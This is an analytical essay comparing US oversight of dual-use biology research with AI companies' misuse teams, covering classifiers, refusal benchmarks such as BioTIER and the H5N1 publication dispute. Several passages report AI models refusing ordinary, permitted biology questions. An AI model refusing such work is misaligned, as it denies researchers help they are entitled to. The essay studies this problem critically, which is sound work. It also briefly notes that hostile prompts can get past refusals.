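# What AI Companies' Misuse Teams Can Learn from the Oversight of Dual-Use Biology

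## Two kinds of gatekeeper: biology's reviewers and AI companies' misuse teams

Dual-use research has a legitimate purpose, but someone could also use its results to cause harm. The best-known examples come from the life sciences. Since the 1970s, biologists, universities, journals and governments have developed ways to let such research proceed while keeping its dangerous results from people who would misuse them. Companies that build large AI models now face the same conflict. A model that can explain virology to a student can explain it to anyone, so each company has to decide which biological questions its models may answer, for whom, and what to do about suspicious users. Those decisions fall to its misuse team, the staff who set, enforce and adjust limits on harmful use.

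### One request, two gatekeepers

Suppose a virologist uses a chatbot to draft a grant application for a study of how a virus evades the immune system, with the stated goal of developing a better vaccine. The text passes through an AI company's filters first, and the university and the funding agency receive much the same text some weeks later. Each has to decide whether to help, but the text alone is not enough to decide. Knowing which viral genes disable an immune defence helps a vaccine designer weaken the virus. It is just as useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen the virus's ability to disable that defence, and that person would cite the same papers and could state the same goal.

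Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by the company that makes the Claude models, describes two applications of roughly this kind. The first concerned chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, and an automated filter blocked it. This proposal troubled Anthropic partly because of the science and partly because a military institute was to do the work, although the researchers appeared to be civilians. The second concerned orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. Claude drafted all of it in about an hour, and did so partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although Anthropic says the findings would have served either purpose.

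Asking applicants about their intentions would not have helped much. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of scientists. Most believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so they would have sincerely reassured a reviewer who questioned them. Anthropic also regards an openly stated wish to do harm as a sign of an unsophisticated user, since a capable one has good reason to sound like a vaccine researcher.

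### Terms and dates

Because so much of biology is dual-use in the loose sense, US policy from 2012 singled out a narrower class for special review, called dual-use research of concern (DURC). In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues quote the core of the official definition, which covers research that "could be directly misapplied to pose a significant threat" to public health and safety. The word "directly" narrows the class considerably, since almost any finding about a pathogen could contribute to harm indirectly.

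Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new or stronger property. Much of it is uncontroversial, such as engineering a bacterium to make human insulin. The disputed experiments make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or harder to treat. US policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for a category termed dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. The virologist's project might fall outside all of these classes if it only removed genes from a virus, but inside several if it transferred those genes to another virus.

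Biosafety guards against accidental exposure or release, and biosecurity against theft and deliberate misuse. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) includes the control of critical information in biosecurity, along with the control of pathogens and toxins. An AI company has no samples that could leak, so its misuse team works almost entirely on controlling information. The team handles information hazards, which are risks that arise from the spread of true information, such as an accurate account of how to make a virus spread more easily. The U.S. Government now counts information hazards among the harms that can bring an experiment under the ban.

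In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued its Guidelines in 1976, and they remain in force, though NIH (2026) has published a draft policy that would replace them. The Fink report, from a committee of the US National Academies, is dated 2004. That year the government also announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises it on dual-use research. The DURC policies date from 2012 for federal agencies and 2014 for research institutions. In October 2014 the government paused funding for selected gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS. In January 2017 the White House issued the guidance behind P3CO (Congressional Research Service, 2025), a framework for reviewing proposals before funding if they were expected to create enhanced potential pandemic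 pathogens. A policy combining DURC and P3CO appeared in May 2024 and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Executive Order 14292, of 5 May 2025, called for a replacement, which is dated 20 July 2026.

### What a misuse team decides

Under most of these policies, an institution that breaks the rules puts its federal grants at risk. A misuse team instead enforces its rules by controlling access to the model. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts the available safeguards into five kinds.

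| Kind of safeguard | Example in biology | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | Removing hazardous material from the training data | Useful knowledge about vaccines goes too, and a model may infer what is missing |
| Behavioural alignment | Training the model to refuse help with weapons | Later training can undo the refusals, and hostile prompts can get past them |
| Detection and intervention | Filters on requests and answers; monitoring of accounts over time | Legitimate questions set off the filters, and monitoring intrudes on privacy |
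| Access control | Staged release, blocked regions, identity checks | Users can disguise where they are, and sanctions lists match real threats poorly |
| Support for the wider ecosystem | Sharing warnings and tools with governments and other organisations | The developer does not control the defences that others build |

The Frontier Model Forum also recorded how established each technique was in July 2025. Every member firm's safety framework mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers. The Forum still classed checks on users' real-world identities as experimental or proposed. The companies had thus started with what users write and were only later turning to who the users are. A university committee, by contrast, knows who the applicant is before it reads the application.

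With these tools, the team must first decide where to draw the line between questions the model answers and questions it refuses. Anthropic's line has moved as its models have improved. Tests indicated that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, were well short of being able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, and the safeguards of that time mostly kept novices away from known weapons. Anthropic says it can no longer give that assurance, and it released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a wide range of dual-use questions. Because the line depends on the model's competence as well as the danger of the subject, one Claude model may answer a question that another refuses.

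Misuse teams then enforce their rules with classifiers, which are automated filters that flag or block requests or answers likely to fall in a forbidden category. Commonly, the classifier gives each text a probability of being forbidden, and the team chooses the probability at which blocking starts. A lower threshold stops more dangerous requests but also more harmless ones, and when dangerous requests are rare, most flags can be false. As a hypothetical example, if ten of a million biology conversations are dangerous, a classifier that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag nine or ten dangerous conversations and about ten thousand harmless ones. Only about one flag in a thousand would then be worth an investigator's time, and thousands of students and scientists would be wrongly refused.

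Such errors create pressure for exceptions. Trusted access gives vetted users a less restricted model than the public gets, and Anthropic has concluded that it cannot safely release its most advanced biological capabilities any other way. The team also decides which accounts to ban. The grounds need not be biological. When the company banned two users who worked on toxins and venoms, it cited its rule against access from regions it does not serve.

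To guide release decisions, members of the Frontier Model Forum have committed to capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model could enable extreme harm unless the developer adds safeguards. If a model reaches a threshold, the company should not release it without those safeguards, and it may start with a small group of closely monitored users before widening access. The commitments leave a lot to judgement. The companies' frameworks list general techniques without specifying which suit biological risks. Test results can also be ambiguous, as they were for Anthropic's recent models, which the company released with tighter safeguards "out of an abundance of caution".

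Misuse teams must also decide what to tell outsiders about their findings, which is itself a dual-use publication decision. A detailed account of misuse can help other developers and governments protect themselves, but it can also help people avoid detection. Anthropic shared findings with authorities and affected AI companies. In public, it withheld research techniques and the names of institutions and countries, on the grounds that the people involved were working scientists whom it did not accuse of intending harm. To its knowledge, no private company had published this sort of evidence before, so it had no settled practice to follow.

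### Where the analogy strains

Pannu and colleagues argue that AI developers should learn from biology. Developers have no common approach to evaluating biological risks, they say, whereas scientists and officials have spent years working out which kinds of research are dangerous and where earlier rules fell short. Their proposal, which concerns tests that a developer runs on a model before release, gives good reason to borrow biology's categories of dangerous work. But biology's procedures may not work for the daily traffic of a chatbot, which is quite a different setting.

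The plainest difference is volume. Most risky experiments in the United States are reviewed by an institutional biosafety committee (IBC), the local committee that must approve certain biological experiments at an institution with NIH funding. At a large university, it may handle hundreds of protocols a year. Federal reviewers have seen far fewer. The 2014 funding pause affected 18 projects, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the federal panel for pandemic pathogens only ever reviewed a handful of experiments, according to the magazine Reason (2025). By Anthropic's count, a single operator of fake dating apps put about 2.36 million messages through Claude in two weeks of April 2026. Funders can also limit the applications they accept. NIH accepts no more than six a year from any one investigator and does not treat applications substantially developed by AI as the applicant's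 original ideas, according to Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes*. An AI company can limit how much each account uses, but its business depends on large numbers of people asking many questions.

Biology's reviewers also have time. Indiana University's *Research Compliance Activity and Turn-Around-Time (TAT) Summary Report* covers the biosafety committee on its Bloomington campus in the year to June 2022. New protocols that went to the full board took a median of 53 to 59 days from submission to approval, depending on the quarter. Minor amendments took a day or two. The new federal board for potential DGOF research, the independent third-party review body (ITPRB), has a target of 90 days, or 30 for urgent cases. A chatbot user expects a reply in seconds, and the model gives one by default unless something stops it, whereas an experiment that needs prior approval can't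 start until someone grants it. Misuse teams do investigate slowly and carefully, but often after the conversations have ended.

Biology's reviewers know who is proposing the work. Under the July 2026 policy, the investigator must attest in writing whether a proposal meets the definition of DGOF or potential DGOF research, and must name the key personnel and their institutions. The U.S. Government can cut off an offender's funding and bar that person from federal life-science money for up to five years. The system relies heavily on investigators' honesty, which suits people with careers to lose, although the ITPRB may audit up to a quarter of the attestations that report no concern. A misuse team often knows only an account, which may not belong to a single person. The account behind the orthopoxvirus application served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. This makes bans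 weak. After Anthropic removed the accounts linked to the chikungunya proposal, the operator of the platform behind them was back within days.

The two kinds of gatekeeper also have different financial incentives. A public funder loses no revenue when it rejects a proposal, while an AI company that refuses a customer may lose the sale. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its misuse report. That does not show that commercial pressure softened any decision, and a company about to list its shares has its own reasons to avoid a catastrophe. Biology's reviewers have conflicts of interest too. Universities depend partly on the grants that their committees review, and even the 2024 policy would have let agencies such as NIH decide which of the experiments they funded deserved tougher scrutiny,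 as Reason points out.

Public rules leave AI companies to decide for themselves how a model should handle most of what a biologist might ask it. The U.S. Government applies the July 2026 ban to experiments that would create a dangerous agent, including one designed on a computer, but does not prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern takes part.

### Five questions for any borrowed mechanism

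Whether a mechanism from biology would work inside an AI company depends on the answers to five questions.

1. Does the reviewer see enough context? The virologist's proposal reads the same whoever wrote it. To judge it, someone has to know about the laboratory, the sponsor and the other work under way, and a filter may have only one exchange to go on.
2. Can it stop the work? Advice that an investigator may ignore differs from a veto, and a veto over funding or over a chatbot's answer is still not control of a laboratory.
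3. Is it independent of those who gain? This applies to a professor's colleagues on a university committee as much as to employees whose company earns money from the user under review.
4. Can it handle the volume? A procedure that works for twenty proposals may still be useful to a misuse team if the team can reserve it for the twenty hardest decisions.
5. Does a refusal merely send the user elsewhere? A scientist whom a federal agency turns down can look for private money or move the work abroad. Anthropic found that the platform behind the chikungunya request had arranged to pass questions that Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Open-weight models, whose parameters are public so that anyone can run or alter them outside the developer's control, make the problem harder still. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that one company's safeguards may become obsolete once others train equally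 capable models without any.

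## Deciding what counts as research of concern

Neither a committee nor a filter can examine everything, so oversight starts by defining what deserves a closer look. There are three main ways to do this. A list of agents covers particular pathogens and toxins and no others. A definition by outcome covers changes that an experiment might produce in any organism, such as making a vaccine useless. A definition by expected consequence is based on how much damage the result could do to public health, farming or the economy.

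A list is the easiest to apply, since a researcher only has to check whether a virus is on it, but it misses any organism that nobody thought to include. Definitions by outcome or consequence cover more, but they require someone to predict the result of an experiment. US policy has mixed the three approaches in different proportions since the Fink report of 2004.

### How the definitions changed

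The Fink committee defined its subject by outcome. It named seven kinds of experiment that scientists should discuss and review before going ahead, namely those that would:

- make a vaccine ineffective;
- make a pathogen resistant to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
- make a pathogen cause more severe disease, or make a harmless microbe cause disease;
- make a pathogen spread more easily;
- change which hosts a pathogen can infect;
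- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection;
- help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

The government's 2012 policy kept most of these outcomes but applied them only to fifteen agents and toxins, among them the Ebola virus, the anthrax bacterium and the smallpox virus. *Improved understanding of biorisk for research involving microbial modification* (Godbold, Hewitt and colleagues, 2023) explains that a project needed review if it used a listed agent and one of seven effects could be "reasonably anticipated". Unlike the Fink committee's list, the 2012 list puts drug resistance and escape from detection together, has no separate entry for weapons, and adds two effects: making a host population more susceptible, and recreating an extinct or eradicated agent.

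P3CO, the 2017 framework, did not use a list. It covered research funded by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent department of NIH, if the work could be "reasonably anticipated" to make a potential pandemic pathogen more lethal or more transmissible. Such a pathogen had to be capable of "wide and uncontrollable spread" among people and of causing serious illness or death. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out that nobody had set a standard for what counts as "reasonably anticipated."

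Godbold and colleagues give an example of the trouble this caused. In 2014 EcoHealth Alliance, a research organisation, proposed to modify coronaviruses to assess their pandemic risk. NIH decided that P3CO did not apply because it did not expect the modified viruses to be more transmissible or more virulent in humans. Some of them then proved more virulent than the original strain in animals altered to resemble humans. This did not show how the viruses would affect people, but it was close enough to the outcome NIH had not expected that the agency received a good deal of criticism.

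The 2024 policy defined two categories of research. Category 1, dual-use research of concern, still required both a listed agent and a listed outcome, but the list of agents was much longer than in 2012. Category 2, which had the higher priority, covered experiments that could increase any pathogen's pandemic potential. The change brought more studies under special review, but fewer than an earlier proposal would have, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).

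In July 2026 the U.S. Government abandoned the list. The seven outcomes in its new definition repeat the 2012 effects almost word for word, but they apply to any microorganism, infectious material or toxin that can harm a living thing or spoil food or equipment. The new definition also drops an exception from 2012, when disrupting immunity counted only if it lacked a "clinical or agricultural justification". A note adds mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that natural life uses.

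In addition to an outcome, the 2026 definition of dangerous research requires that the work be capable of "significant negative societal consequences". The U.S. Government's examples are a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system and trade losses in an important farm commodity.

Whether an experiment is banned or only reviewed depends on how likely it is to produce one of the seven outcomes. Research is DGOF, and can't receive federal money, if it seeks or achieves one of these outcomes or runs a "substantial risk" of achieving one. Research that "could potentially" produce one is potential DGOF, and a federal agency may fund it after review by the new independent board. The U.S. Government explains potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the judgement of people with relevant expertise. They need not be confident that the outcome will occur, but an outcome they consider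 technically possible but highly unlikely does not count. The policy doesn't explain "substantial risk" in a similar way, so the upper boundary of potential DGOF, where the ban begins, is less clear than the lower one.

### Mousepox and tuberculosis

In 2001, Australian researchers published an experiment on mousepox, a mouse virus related to smallpox. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* explains that they wanted a way to control mouse populations. Their modified virus killed mice that a vaccine should have protected, which raised the fear that someone could make the same change to smallpox. Godbold and colleagues report that the virus killed 60% of the vaccinated mice and all of the genetically resistant ones, while *Dual-use decision making* reports that it killed all of the vaccinated mice and 60% of the resistant ones.

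The researchers called the result "totally unexpected". A later critique argued that earlier studies of related viruses had "fully predicted" it. A definition that depends on foresight could therefore have missed the experiment, because the specialists closest to the work could honestly have reported no concern. The table applies each definition to the experiment as it would have looked in advance.

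| Definition | Organisms covered | Would it have caught the mousepox experiment in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Fink report, 2004 | Any | Yes, if someone had predicted the effect on vaccination |
| DURC policy, 2012 | Fifteen agents and toxins | No, since mousepox was not listed |
| P3CO, 2017 | Potential pandemic pathogens of humans | No, since mousepox is not a human threat |
| 2024 policy | A longer list, plus any pathogen whose pandemic potential the work could increase | Probably not, for the same two reasons |
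| 2026 policy | Any harmful agent | Yes, if experts had seen a non-trivial likelihood of the outcome and of serious consequences |

The 2026 definition therefore handles this case better than its three predecessors, but only if the reviewers agree with the critique rather than the researchers. It also partly addresses unexpected results, because it requires investigators to keep reassessing their work and stop at once if it may have become DGOF. Stopping would prevent further experiments, but the researchers would already have the virus and know how it behaves.

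A policy can also cover too much research. After the executive order of May 2025, NIH told researchers to identify work that might be dangerous gain-of-function research, and in July it announced that it was suspending 40 projects. About half involved tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a news report from the journal *Science*. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and responds to antibiotics, so scientists do not usually regard the bacterium as a likely source of a dangerous outbreak. Some of the other suspended projects studied the antibodies that the immune system makes against deadly viruses, and did not work directly with pathogens.

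Defining research of concern by its outcome can easily produce this result. Tuberculosis researchers often study drug resistance, and conferring resistance to a useful drug is one of the listed outcomes. Some of that work may deserve review, since a strain that resisted the main drugs would be hard to treat, but most of it seems unlikely to cause the sort of national emergency that the consequence test describes. Reason reports that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list of suspended grants, because it included bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. The 2012 policy would not have covered the tuberculosis work, because the bacterium was not among its fifteen agents.

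Projects that NIH had paused before the 2026 policy will stay paused until the agency sets its own requirements, according to *NIH Announces U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a notice from the University of California, San Francisco, to its researchers.

### The dispute over the 2026 wording

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Stanford University, has long argued for stricter control of risky pathogen research. But SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that he thinks officials could apply the 2026 policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy is meant to discourage infectious disease research in general. She also says that researchers do experiments because they can't always predict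 the results, a point the mousepox case supports.

Neither opposes oversight itself. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the 2024 policy an A minus when it appeared and called it clearer and more specific than the earlier guidance. Gronvall was also broadly positive, though she warned that the policy's success would depend on how officials interpreted it. Their harsher view of the 2026 text suggests that its wording is a large part of the problem.

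The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) objects that the distinction between DGOF and potential DGOF is "ambiguous as written" and that scientists face a high penalty for misjudging it. This seems right, since only one of the categories is banned. A cautious scientist who can't tell a non-trivial likelihood from a substantial risk may drop the experiment rather than submit it for review.

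The government defends the change by arguing that danger depends on what research could lead to, which a limited list of pathogens predicts poorly. HHS makes the same argument and says the new approach preserves work on vaccines and treatments. The government also presents the policy as a "single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The case against lists is stronger than the claim of clarity. Mousepox is good evidence for it, and Godbold and colleagues note that British funders have reviewed proposals across all the life sciences for the same outcomes without a list of pathogens. But the new standard still depends on judgement at each step. It improves on P3CO by stating whose expectations count and by excluding remote possibilities, and it leaves the practical details to each funding agency's guidance.

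Godbold and colleagues propose labelling genetic sequences by what they do during an infection, such as suppressing the immune system, so that reviewers could recognise a worrying function even in an obscure microbe. But the labels would need further sorting. The team counts at least 24 of the roughly 27 proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19 as coming from sequences of concern, so a simple flag would mark almost the whole virus.

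### Carrying the definitions over to AI

Pannu and colleagues advise AI developers against relying on a list of pathogens, though such lists are appealing because software can search for names. Biotechnology increasingly moves parts of one organism into another, so a dangerous trait may not stay in a familiar species, and a list can create a false sense of security. They accept that lists provide clear rules and remain useful for controlling access to the organisms themselves.

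As an alternative, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) define dual-use capabilities of concern. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, they went through the seven effects listed in the 2012 policy and described what an AI model might contribute to each. For increased transmissibility, for example, the capability is designing how a pathogen spreads within or between species. The version published in 2025 did the same for the categories in the 2024 policy. By then, scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of the capabilities it gave as examples.

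Developers would turn each capability into a standard test and decide in advance what score should trigger safeguards. They would start with capabilities that could help start a pandemic. Toxins and pathogens that do not spread from person to person would come later because they do more limited harm. Few companies worked this way when the proposal first appeared. Of twelve developers that Pannu and colleagues examined in March 2024, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published specific thresholds.

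Tests of this kind help a company decide whether a model needs safeguards before release. To decide which questions the safeguards should block, a misuse team also needs a definition it can apply to a single message.

### BioTIER: sorting questions into three tiers

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has built a benchmark around such a definition. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe how fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote 542 questions and requests, each of which had to win consensus approval over three rounds of review. The specialists sorted them into three tiers:

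- **Catastrophe Avoidance (249 prompts)** covers a narrow range of the most dangerous topics, such as obtaining high-risk pathogens. Models should refuse these to everyone, apart from specially vetted people who test the safeguards.
- **Biomedical DURC (149 prompts)** covers research knowledge with notable potential for misuse, including general methods of virus engineering. Models should refuse these to the public and answer them for verified researchers.
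- **Related Biology (144 prompts)** covers harmless biology, including general or widely known information about risky subjects. Models should answer these for anyone.

BioTIER's middle tier has no real equivalent in the federal definitions, which classify research regardless of who proposes it. BioTIER makes the answer depend on the user as well, so it requires a way to check who the user is. The benchmark also uses a list of pathogens in a secondary role, tagging prompts about organisms that the US government already regulates so that a company can restrict them even for verified researchers.

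Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models from ten developers and gave each model every prompt ten times. If the developer's filter blocked the request, they recorded a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models judged by majority vote whether the reply contained the substance of what the user had asked for. A useful answer with a warning still counted as an answer, and a vague reply about a related topic counted as a refusal. All three judges agreed in about 96% of cases.

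Across the two restricted tiers, refusal rates ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The highest rate for an open-weight model was 47.1%. All 52 models consistently refused only ten of the 398 restricted prompts, so developers agree little on what to refuse. Nearly every model did poorly on one topic in the most dangerous tier, and most answered every prompt on it. Marshall and colleagues don't name the topic, for safety reasons.

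Most models also answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts. The main exceptions were the strictest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 (76.3%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (78.7%). Their mistakes clustered on subjects close to the boundary.

These scores measure a refusal policy and are weak evidence of danger. BioTIER does not assess whether an answer was accurate or would have helped anyone do harm. It uses single messages in English and does not test whether a determined user could get past a model's refusals over a longer conversation.

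The scores also change after a model's release. Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four models in July 2026, and SecureBio has since begun regular monitoring. The later results below come from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

| Model | Period in 2026 | Restricted prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% to 73.5% | Almost unchanged |
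| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% to 52.3% | Almost unchanged |
| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% to 68.0% | Almost unchanged |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% to 95.0% | Almost unchanged |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% to about 80% | Slight rise, at 97–99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | About 99% throughout | 37.3% to 56.7% |

Gemini's change seems to come from a new or stricter filter outside the model. In May, all the refusals came from the model itself, but by July Google's system was blocking almost all of the refused requests before the model could answer. Within a week, Claude Opus 5.5 began to answer far more harmless questions while still refusing almost as many dangerous ones. Federal officials have taken years to revise a definition, and they publish the new text. An AI company can change which questions it refuses in days, which helps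 it correct mistakes quickly, but a researcher may find that a question answered last month is now refused. A company's own launch report can also go out of date without anyone outside noticing.

### How often models refuse legitimate biology

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which introduced the benchmark, described the refusal of legitimate science as a problem for only a minority of models. Most of the models SecureBio follows still don't have this problem, but newer models can be much stricter than the ones in the original study. Claude Opus 5.5 refused nearly two-thirds of the harmless prompts in October.

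Refusing more does not necessarily mean judging better. Weidener and Brkić (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote 141 research prompts in matched groups of three, which kept the task the same and varied only the biological risk. Nineteen models refused between 0.1% and 94.6% of them. To separate judgement from general caution, the study used a measure called Youden's J:

J = share of clearly dangerous prompts refused − share of harmless prompts refused

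A model scores zero if it refuses everything or refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, although six models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at spotting dual-use requests. On dual-use prompts, nine models expressed reservations but gave partial help, which a simple count of refusals and answers would miss.

Such results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. The online tracker for *RefusalBench* shows Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model, refusing 91% of harmless prompts. The same model answered about 98% or more of the harmless prompts in BioTIER. At most one of these benchmarks can be a good guide to an ordinary biologist's experience with the model, and a misuse team that tuned its filter to one could do badly on the other.

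Another benchmark, described in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), gives AI agents longer research tasks, 61 of them routine and 46 with a concealed hazard. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, by the same team, reports that the services of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all tended to refuse the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. If that pattern holds in ordinary use, the safeguards are responding more to how a request looks than to what it could lead to. The team could not separate the effect of the filters from that of other safeguards.

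In September 2026 Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models how a soap-like plant compound removes human cells from clinical samples, a routine step before sequencing the microbes in them. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Claude Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered, at a total cost of less than five dollars. Quick, an expert on the technique, gave Opus 5 75% and the open-weight models between 60% and 85%.

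One prompt is weak evidence, because a single refusal in a single attempt is statistically compatible with any true refusal rate from about 2.5% to 100%. Quick also both wrote the question and marked the answers. Anthropic has since relaxed the filter on Opus 5.5. BioTIER is much better evidence that this model refused too much in the autumn of 2026. The comparison adds a concrete case in which refusing a harmless question protected nobody, because a scientist could get a good answer elsewhere for a few cents.

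### What a 1% error rate costs

A model should refuse about three-quarters of BioTIER's prompts when they come from the public. Such prompts are much rarer in real conversations. Suppose that 20 of a million conversations about biology are seriously concerning, and that the team uses the classifier from the earlier example, which catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 19 concerning conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 527 would be worth pursuing. If a person needs ten minutes to read each flagged conversation, reading them all would take about 1,670 hours, which is close to a year's work for one employee and 88 hours for each concerning conversation found. If each flag needed an hour of a virologist's time, the team would need about six virologists full-time for a year.

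One per cent is not an unusually high error rate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) records that the model Beam refused 64.6% of BioTIER's restricted prompts and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones, refusing the other 2.8%. At that rate, a million harmless conversations would produce about 28,000 mistaken refusals. The real number would probably be lower, because BioTIER deliberately includes many harmless questions that are close to the boundary with restricted ones.

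A second filter can reduce the work considerably. Suppose it examines only the flagged conversations and passes on 90% of the concerning ones and 5% of the false alarms. A human reviewer then receives about 17 concerning conversations and 500 harmless ones, and needs 86 hours to read them. But the system now misses three concerning conversations instead of one.

The benefit depends on the second filter having information that the first lacked, such as the rest of the conversation or the account's history. The 2026 policy on pathogens relies on the same principle. Its broad definition of potential DGOF catches many projects, which the federal board then judges using a full risk assessment. If both filters react to the same alarming words, they will make many of the same mistakes. The last column of the table assumes that half of the false alarms get through the second filter for this reason.

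| | One filter | Second filter with new information | Second filter with similar blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning conversations found | 19 | 17 | 17 |
| False alarms | 10,000 | 500 | 5,000 |
| Hours of human review | 1,670 | 86 | 836 |
| Concerning conversations missed | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The figure of 20 is a guess, and it affects the result as much as the quality of the filter does. With 200 concerning conversations in the million, the single filter would find 190, and one flag in 54 would be worth pursuing. A misuse team can't easily find out which figure is closer. It could read a random sample of the conversations that the filter let through, but if the true figure is 20, only one concerning conversation remains among roughly 990,000.

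## Reviewing publications: why the last checkpoint is weak

A definition of dangerous research is most useful before an experiment starts, but journal editors apply theirs after it ends. By the time editors receive a manuscript, the researchers have the result and any organism they made, and they have often told colleagues. Editors can only decide whether to spread the knowledge further. Even so, the best-known disputes over dual-use research have been about that decision.

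### How a journal reviews a dangerous paper

The current practice goes back to January 2003, a little over a year after someone mailed anthrax to American newsrooms and politicians. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* (2013), the US government was considering new rules on publication, and editors wanted to act first. Scientists, publishers and security officials met for a day at the National Academy of Sciences in Washington. A smaller group stayed on to draft a joint position.

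In their *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security*, Atlas, Campbell and colleagues (2003) agreed that some information is too useful to terrorists to publish, although they could not "capture it with lists or definitions". Under the statement, if an editor concludes that the likely harm outweighs the benefit, the paper "should be modified, or not be published". The 32 signatories, who included the editors of *Nature*, *Science* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (*PNAS*), also committed to publishing enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work. A misuser would want the same detail, and the signatories did not say how to resolve this conflict.

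*Biorisk Management Case Study* (Gordon, Casini and colleagues, 2023) describes one of the most developed review procedures, used by the American Society for Microbiology (ASM). Software searches every manuscript sent to the society's 16 journals for worrying keywords, including the names of agents on a federal list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. A person also works through a set of questions about possible misuse. If either check raises a concern, the editor-in-chief looks at the paper and may refer it to a committee that includes current and former members of the NSABB.

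An editor with a worrying paper can publish it unchanged, publish it with an explanatory editorial, ask the authors to change or remove something, or reject it. Editors can also seek the government's advice, but they don't have to follow it. *One Study, Two Paths* (Holtcamp, 2012) recounts how HHS asked *PNAS* in 2005 not to publish a model of a botulinum toxin attack on the US milk supply. The journal published it anyway and argued in an editorial that the public should know about the danger.

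The July 2026 policy changes little for journals. The U.S. Government suggests that they consider a stricter review for potential DGOF research. No rule requires a journal to ask for details, but if it does, the authors must describe their precautions and say whether their institutional review entity (IRE), the local body that assesses dual-use risk, has reviewed the work.

### The bird flu papers

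H5N1 is a strain of bird flu that rarely infects people but has killed many of those it infects. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths. The true death rate is uncertain, because people with mild infections may never see a doctor. Nearly all the patients had caught the virus from poultry, and nobody knew whether it could ever spread easily from person to person. The answer mattered to governments deciding how much to invest in vaccines and other preparations.

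The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, funded research into whether H5N1 bird flu could become transmissible between mammals. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had produced an H5N1 virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had independently made a hybrid virus that did the same.

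The results were less alarming than some of the headlines. Kawaoka's virus did not kill the ferrets, and existing vaccines and antiviral drugs worked against it. Fouchier's spread less easily than seasonal flu and caused milder disease, according to the Congressional Research Service, and ferrets that had been exposed to seasonal flu were immune. But the authors supplied important clarifications only in February 2012, several months into the dispute.

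In December 2011 all 23 members of the NSABB voted to advise the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, they were mainly concerned about deliberate misuse, a risk they did not think the benefits to medicine and the monitoring of wild birds could justify. They worried less, at least at first, about accidents in laboratories that copied the experiments. The board also urged the government to set up a secure way to give the missing details to people with a legitimate need.

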